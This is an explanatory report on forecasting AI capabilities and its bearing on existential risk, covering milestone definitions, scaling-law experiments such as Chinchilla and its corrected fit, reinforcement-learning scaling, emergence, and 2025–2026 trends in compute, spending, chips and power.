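# Forecasting AI Capabilities over the Next Several Years, and What the Forecasts Mean for Existential Risk Today

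## What AI forecasts predict, and the terms they use

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will be able to do a particular thing. Companies forecast to plan purchases of chips and electricity, and governments do so to plan rules. Some researchers forecast because they think very capable AI could create an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses the ability to shape its future.

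Those researchers often claim that AI systems much more capable than today's are likely to exist within years, that people can know this now, and that people's concern today should already reflect it.

Someone could accept one of these steps and reject another. They could agree that stronger systems are coming but think that nobody can say much about them in advance, or trust the forecasts completely but deny that capability alone is a reason for alarm. The claim is also vague until someone defines "much more capable" and "likely", and much of the public argument about AI dates depends on what those words mean.

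### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. It is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for turning an input such as text into an output.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the network a huge amount of text, has it repeatedly predict the next word fragment, and adjusts its parameters to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network has learned a lot of language, facts and computer code, but it does not reliably respond in useful ways.

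In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Automatic checks are practical to run millions of times, which favors subjects where success can be checked that way. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined. This is a problem for forecasters because the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the ones on which training works best.

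Both stages use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 extrapolation commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats computing power as the main driver of progress. It holds that better algorithms also matter, but largely because they let developers use more computing power effectively.

Models also use computing power each time they answer. A trained model can reason at length in writing before it replies, try several approaches, run code and check the result. The programmer Simon Willison often asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. His *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) compares the drawings that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced at three effort settings. They cost 11.55 cents, 17.70 cents and 88.71 cents, and the most expensive was the most detailed. What a model can do therefore depends on the budget it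 is given. People call a model an agent when it works for a long time with tools, such as a browser or a command line.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs several and publishes a combined score. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's model ranks first of 74 with a score of 65, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models. It needed about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task.

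In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions also leak into training data and inflate scores. Epoch AI adds that forecasters can extrapolate only from benchmarks on which models have already begun to improve, because scores near zero show no trend to extend.

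### Capability, use and milestones

Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The AGI forecast is about what some system can do, and that system may exist for a while inside one company before many people use it. Jobs change only after employers adopt the system and reorganize work around it.

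The gap between a capability and its use in the economy has sometimes been very long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch), so electrification is a poor guide to how long the gap will be for AI. Forecasters should still be asked whether they are predicting a capability or its economic use. For some dangers, the date of the capability matters more, since a system able to break into computer networks can do harm before it visibly affects the economy.

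Milestones such as "human-level AI" cause more trouble, because each one bundles many capabilities under a single name. The definitions in circulation set very different bars:

- **AGI**, in the sense OpenAI's charter made familiar, is a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Which work counts, and how much is "most", remains open.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
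- **A superhuman AI researcher** is a system that can do the job of the best human AI researchers, and do it faster.
- **Transformative AI** is a matter of effects, whatever the system's skills: a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Definitions can change even within a single document. In the summary of their review, Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence", a standard phrase in expert surveys, as machines that outperform humans at every task. Two chapters later, it means systems that can do most professions about as well as a typical person, which is a far lower standard. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked and revised it. Survey answers also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for full automation of labor was 69 years later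 than the median date for high-level machine intelligence.

### Median, mode and range

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, because no forecaster knows which year a milestone will arrive. Reducing that spread to one number causes confusion.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this lopsided shape, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost without limit. The mode then falls earlier than the median, and a reader who hears only one of them will misread the forecast.

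In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a story about AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was a modal year. The median for AGI was already 2028 for one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for another, Eli Lifland. When the group later published a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the whole difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had slipped by about two and a half years, to December 2030, rather than the three and a half years that the mistaken comparison implies.

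A forecaster can also fix the date and assign probabilities to different outcomes. Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026 for the time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a time horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

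Some forecasts apply only under a condition, for example that no government steps in to slow AI development. Quoting their numbers without the condition changes the prediction.

### The arithmetic of exponential growth

Many quantities in AI have grown exponentially for years at a stretch, which means that they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. Researchers usually report such growth as a doubling time. To turn it into a yearly factor:

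yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.7 times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. One that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, so it grows by a factor of eight.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
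| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |

Forecasters argue over a few months of doubling time because small differences compound, as the right-hand column shows. Doubling times of four and seven months are hard to tell apart in a short, noisy record, but after three years their projections differ by a factor of more than 14.

Cotra's range comes from the same calculation. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and another year of that trend would give just under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. Doubling every four months for a year would have given 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile.

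The formula converts one description of a trend into another, but it is not evidence that the trend will last. An eightfold rise in a measured quantity also does not necessarily make a system eight times as useful or as dangerous.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Anthropic released its current top public model on November 9 under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 carries safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available to approved organizations for work in those fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) details the model's solutions to two open problems in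 theoretical physics. OpenAI released two models later that month. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these announcements are better evidence of what a model can do at its best than of how often it succeeds.

Mathematical results are easier to verify because a computer can check them. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed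 it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

A related task, translating a known human proof into Lean, got faster within a single autumn. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September. In November Anthropic put the time at 30 hours, about a ninth as long. Elapsed time also depends on how many copies of a model work at once, so the ratio overstates what anyone can infer about skill alone.

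In 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated from benchmarks that by 2030 AI would be able to help mathematicians formalize proof sketches. It listed autonomously proving a substantial new theorem among the tasks on which scaling had not yet improved performance much. Epoch AI offered its extrapolations as a minimum, and they have held up as one, though they would have been far too low as a best guess about mathematics.

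Other abilities lag well behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update on November 20 titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a result from July 2026, before the current models came out, in which frontier models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving and scored far below expert humans.

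When a model's abilities are this uneven, people can disagree about whether it has reached a milestone. The business professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Anyone who thinks AGI must be able to learn a board game by playing it will disagree, even if they accept the same test results.

### Where the evidence comes from

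Evidence about the next few years comes from several kinds of work. Researchers train series of models with increasing computing power and record how the errors fall. Others track the inputs to AI development, including money, chips, electricity, data and better algorithms, while evaluators such as METR measure what the resulting systems can do. AI companies have begun to study how much AI speeds up their own research, and theorists build mathematical models of what would happen if AI did most of that research. Surveys and forecasting contests collect human judgments, which can later be scored against events. This evidence bears on how capable AI systems will become and how well people can predict it. Whether a forecast should change anyone's level of concern today depends partly on how beliefs should respond to news that one already expects. Whether to act on the forecast early depends on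 how long protective measures take to work.

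## Scaling experiments: how performance changes with computing power

The largest training runs cost so much that a developer usually gets only one attempt. Its researchers therefore first train many small models with the same recipe, measure each one's performance, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the model they plan to build. They can check the prediction after training the large model. The fitted formula is called a scaling law, but it only summarizes measurements, and no theory guarantees that it holds outside the measured range.

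Researchers usually measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Researchers average the loss over millions of tokens, so lucky and unlucky guesses mostly cancel out and the average changes smoothly as models improve.

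### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the training compute, in the best way they could find, cut it by about 11%.

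The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones and a similar number of parameters. This helps forecasters, who would learn little from small models if every design choice changed the result.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave practical advice that turned out to be wrong. They recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trained most of them on only about 300 billion tokens.

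Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the mistake to the training schedule. A training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, and the model benefits fully only if the adjustments reach their minimum at about the time the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than if they had been planned as short runs. The loss did fall smoothly, but the curves were misleading about the best way to use a given amount of computing power, and companies spent a great deal of money following them.

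### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of its three methods, the group chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. At a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on less text. Loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data. The researchers found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget and extrapolated the trend to the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model.

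The line implied that Gopher should have been about four times smaller and trained on over four times as much text. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same training compute as Gopher, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

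The third method summarized all the runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the predicted loss of the finished model.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is a floor. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- **A/N^a** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The constant A sets its size and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
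- **B/D^b** is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and b playing the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model the size of Chinchilla, the calculation is:

- limited size: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- limited data: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

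For 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the two extra terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this second model needs 100 times as much compute as the first.

A hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 6%, which halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 above the floor to 0.12. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (its geometric mean) rises from about 14% to 16%. The formula doesn't predict whether this improvement would enable a model to write a working program when it couldn't before.

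### A mistake in the fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each dot's position and color. The published constants fitted these points badly.

There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants, and the exponent on the data term is sensitive to rounding. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up. The error bars were a clue, since bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

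L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times each | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The correction strengthened the main practical finding. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the group's other two methods. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with those methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. But the predicted gain from a hundred times more computing power fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

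This sort of fragility is common. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that choices of formula, training setup and fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers leave out details needed to replicate them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

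Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule closely, for a reason unrelated to the correction. The rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train some small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Predicting GPT-4 before it existed

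The most famous test of a scaling law on a frontier model appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no partial results from GPT-4's training run.

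OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to an ability: GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that later models saturated. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4's training finished, it recorded predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one plotted in the report, was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

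This is impressive, but the method works only on problems that the small models already solve at least occasionally, a limit that Epoch AI notes for benchmarks in general. It therefore does not cover abilities that are completely new to the large model.

OpenAI also published no advance prediction for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given the odds, when a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so a simple extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

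OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation. The Marin project, which develops language models in public, has since run a similar test that outsiders can inspect. According to the model page for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered in advance a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the training run's computing power and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. On a loss of about 2, that would be an error of 0.004, much smaller than the gains in the worked example. The run used only about a sixth of Chinchilla's training compute.

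### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

All of these laws describe pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the natural measure is the share of problems a model solves. That share cannot go above 100%, so a power law that rises without limit is unsuitable for it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation:

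R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s is the steepness. For the group's own recipe, s was about 2. At that value, a model has made 50% of its total gain at C_half, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. Each of these doublings uses as much compute as all the training before it but adds a smaller gain than the previous one.

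The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). In their biggest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, fitted the curve to its performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and used it to predict performance over the next 50,000. The model's actual performance stayed close to the prediction. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training to predict its progress up to 45,000.

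The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, using greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. Starting from a larger model raised it much further, and the larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some recipes that looked best with little compute ended up worse when given a lot of it. So when a reinforcement learning run stops improving, it may have reached only the limit of its particular recipe.

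These forecasts also extrapolate much less far than the pretraining ones. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to two to three times the computing power in their data, whereas OpenAI extrapolated to ten thousand times when it predicted GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues also checked their curves mainly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such predictions carry over to other subjects. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus some coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks but were less reliable for coding and planning.

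The group compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a pattern Meta has reported for its Muse Spark model. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. The good fit at step 200 therefore gave little basis for predicting which run was about to slow down.

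### Computing power spent on answers

The simplest way to use more computing power after training is to have the model try a problem many times. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance and a hundred make success almost certain. When p is 0.1%, a hundred tries still give less than a 10% chance.

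Cheng and colleagues measured this with up to 1,024 tries per problem. On a task called BoxNet, the original Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems with a single try and 34.0% with 1,024. If its chance of success had been 3.8% on every problem, a thousand tries would have solved nearly all of them. Its chance on most problems must therefore have been much lower, and about two-thirds of the problems remained unsolved even with a thousandfold increase in computing power.

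After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the single-try score on BoxNet rose to 9.9% and the 1,024-try score to 51.0%. But the most common result across benchmarks, especially in mathematics, was that training raised the single-try score and lowered the 1,024-try score. The trained model became better at using the approaches it used most and tried fewer others. On the questions the researchers examined in detail, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

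This suggests that reinforcement learning partly works by making the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. That is valuable because few users want to search through a thousand answers for a correct one. The result also suggests that some of the gains will run out once the model is reliable at those tasks. Reinforcement learning may also teach the model new strategies, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. However, 16 attempts are too few to show that those strategies were really new.

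Repeated attempts also help only when there is a way to pick out the right answer, so they are most useful on tasks where answers can be checked automatically, as is the case with reinforcement learning.

Longer reasoning is another way to use more computing power on an answer. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of a response during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling. The extra length was therefore worthwhile only with a large training budget.

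### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If many abilities are like this, a dangerous one could appear in a new model without any warning in the measurements of earlier models.

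Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the Stanford group gave partial credit, most of the apparent jumps turned into smooth curves.

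The same thing happens with the Marin models on multiple-choice tests. Below about 10^21 training operations, their accuracy stays close to chance, even though the probability they give to the right answer rises smoothly with compute. The team therefore predicts the probabilities from training compute, then uses results from other models to convert them into scores.

The second step is harder than it looks, partly because a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will pick it if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong answers, as well as how much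 it will give the right one.

Some newer methods avoid the conversion. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al.) predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget. It reports that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which an error in the first step carries over into the second.

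*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, uses about 100 public models rather than training new ones. It summarizes each model by a few general ability scores and relates those scores to performance on harder tasks. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from weaker models alone. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler tests. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those simpler results.

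The Stanford reply therefore seems right about many of the original examples, but it does not show that every ability has early signs. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* documents curves that bend, including on arithmetic tasks, and describes them with a formula that smoothly joins several power laws. The formula can fit a bend that the data already cover, but if the bend lies beyond the largest model tested, the data may contain no sign of it.

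### When more of the same becomes something different

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in a 2022 essay series called *More Is Different for AI* that larger systems can differ in kind from smaller ones. He compared them to uranium, which starts a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed tightly together. An AI example is the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which became prominent with GPT-3 although nobody had trained the model specifically to do it. Steinhardt concluded that researchers should take thought experiments about future systems seriously, because experiments on current systems can miss important ways that future ones may differ.

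The Stanford result is compatible with this, because a quantity can rise smoothly and still have abrupt consequences. As a lump of uranium grows, the average number of new fissions that each fission triggers rises smoothly, but the explosive change comes when that number passes one.

Something similar can happen with AI agents. If a task takes 100 steps and a single error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% accuracy per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so their success rate probably rises less sharply. Still, giving agents partial credit offers little reassurance about whether they can complete a break-in.

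Physicists could calculate the critical mass of uranium in advance because they had a theory that connected the amount of uranium to the start of a self-sustaining chain reaction. AI researchers have no comparable theory for most abilities. They can predict that a model's loss will fall to 1.81, but they have no general way to work out what that model will be able to do.

### Good averages, no dates

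Scaling laws predict what the AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called "coarse-but-useful measures" of capability. That description still seems about right. The predictions were enough to persuade companies to pay for enormous training runs, since managers could be fairly confident that a bigger model would be better on average. They are much less useful for forecasting when AI will first be able to do a particular task.

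The predictions also assume that training methods stay roughly the same. The pretraining laws of 2020 and 2022 had no term for reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which later produced breakthroughs on several benchmarks, so they could not predict when those gains would come or how large they would be. Epoch AI argues that this does not count against the scaling view, because many researchers had expected that models would need to make better use of computing power while answering, and the method started working once models were large enough. But it also accepts that such breakthroughs are hard to predict, and that nobody knows how much more scaling general intelligence would take.

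A scaling law shows how performance changes with computing power, so even a perfect one could not by itself predict when AI systems will reach a given level of performance. The timing also depends on how quickly developers increase the computing power they use, which in turn depends on money, chips, electricity and data.

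## Records of spending, chips, power, data and algorithms

To estimate how much computing power a future model will have, forecasters usually start with how fast that power has grown. They look for the causes of the growth and extend the trend if they find nothing likely to stop it. They can do the same for the money, chips, electricity and text that developers need.

Extending past trends is a crude method, but it has a decent record. Epoch AI, which relied on it in *AI in 2030*, notes that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. This is only one success, but it covers the years in which ChatGPT turned AI from a research field into an industry.

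### The projection of September 2025

Training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and Epoch AI found no compelling reason for that growth to stop before 2030. If the trend continued, developers would train the largest model of 2030 with about 10^29 operations. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many.

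Epoch AI described a training run of 10^29 operations as using about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Growth of four times a year gives a factor of 1,024 after five years, but the multiple depends on the starting model. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^29 operations would be only about 200 times as large.

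A cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. A developer could spread that cost over many models, so each would account for billions of dollars. The leading companies' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the purchase.

The total computing power of the world's AI chips was growing 2.3 times a year, more slowly than training compute, which was growing 4.5 times a year. Both trends could continue for a while because a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of that total. But at these rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five and a half years, in early 2031. Training compute therefore cannot keep growing this fast much beyond 2030 unless chip production speeds up.

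Electric power for the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.1 a year and had passed 100 megawatts. Epoch AI projected about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend held, and at least several gigawatts if growth fell slightly short. Training datasets had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and Epoch AI expected them to keep growing, with human writing making up a smaller share.

### The same figures in late 2026

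Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, has newer values for most of these quantities. Researchers compare computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4 to 5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Cost of training them | 2.5 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.49 times a year |
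| World AI computing power | 2.3 times a year (installed chips) | 2.5 times a year (new chips sold) |
| Largest cluster or data center | over 100,000 H100s | equivalent of 1.5 million H100s |
| Largest power demand | over 100 megawatts (training run) | approaching 1 gigawatt (data center) |

The growth rates are averages over different periods, so a higher number on the right does not always mean that growth sped up. The 1.49, for example, covers only the years since 2023.

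The right-hand column also shows that most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets. Spending on a training run grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing power each dollar bought grew by a factor of 1.49. Together these give a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. If budgets stayed flat, training compute would rise about fivefold in four years as chips improved, compared with 625-fold on the present trend.

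The fivefold rate is less certain for 2026 than for earlier years. Josh You acknowledges in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. At least one important model, GPT-5, also broke the pattern. Earlier GPT releases had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to keep up. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding.

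Spending is easier to observe from outside. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that companies' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before and close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. It also gives an expected total of over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts AI investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Part of that goes to leases and power contracts for later years.

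Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These budgets cover experiments and serving customers as well as training, so outsiders cannot work out the size of any one training run from them.

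Construction plans suggest that growth at individual sites may slow. The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents now to about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the larger site that Epoch AI mentions for that date, should have only 3.7 million. However, someone may build a bigger site, and developers can train a model across several sites.

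### Better algorithms and effective compute

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Anson Ho explains the usual way of expressing this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, it is worth as much as tripling the compute. Researchers therefore multiply the two:

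effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 13.5 each year, and by 13.5^4, or about 33,000, over four years. Training compute contributes a factor of 410 and better algorithms a factor of 81.

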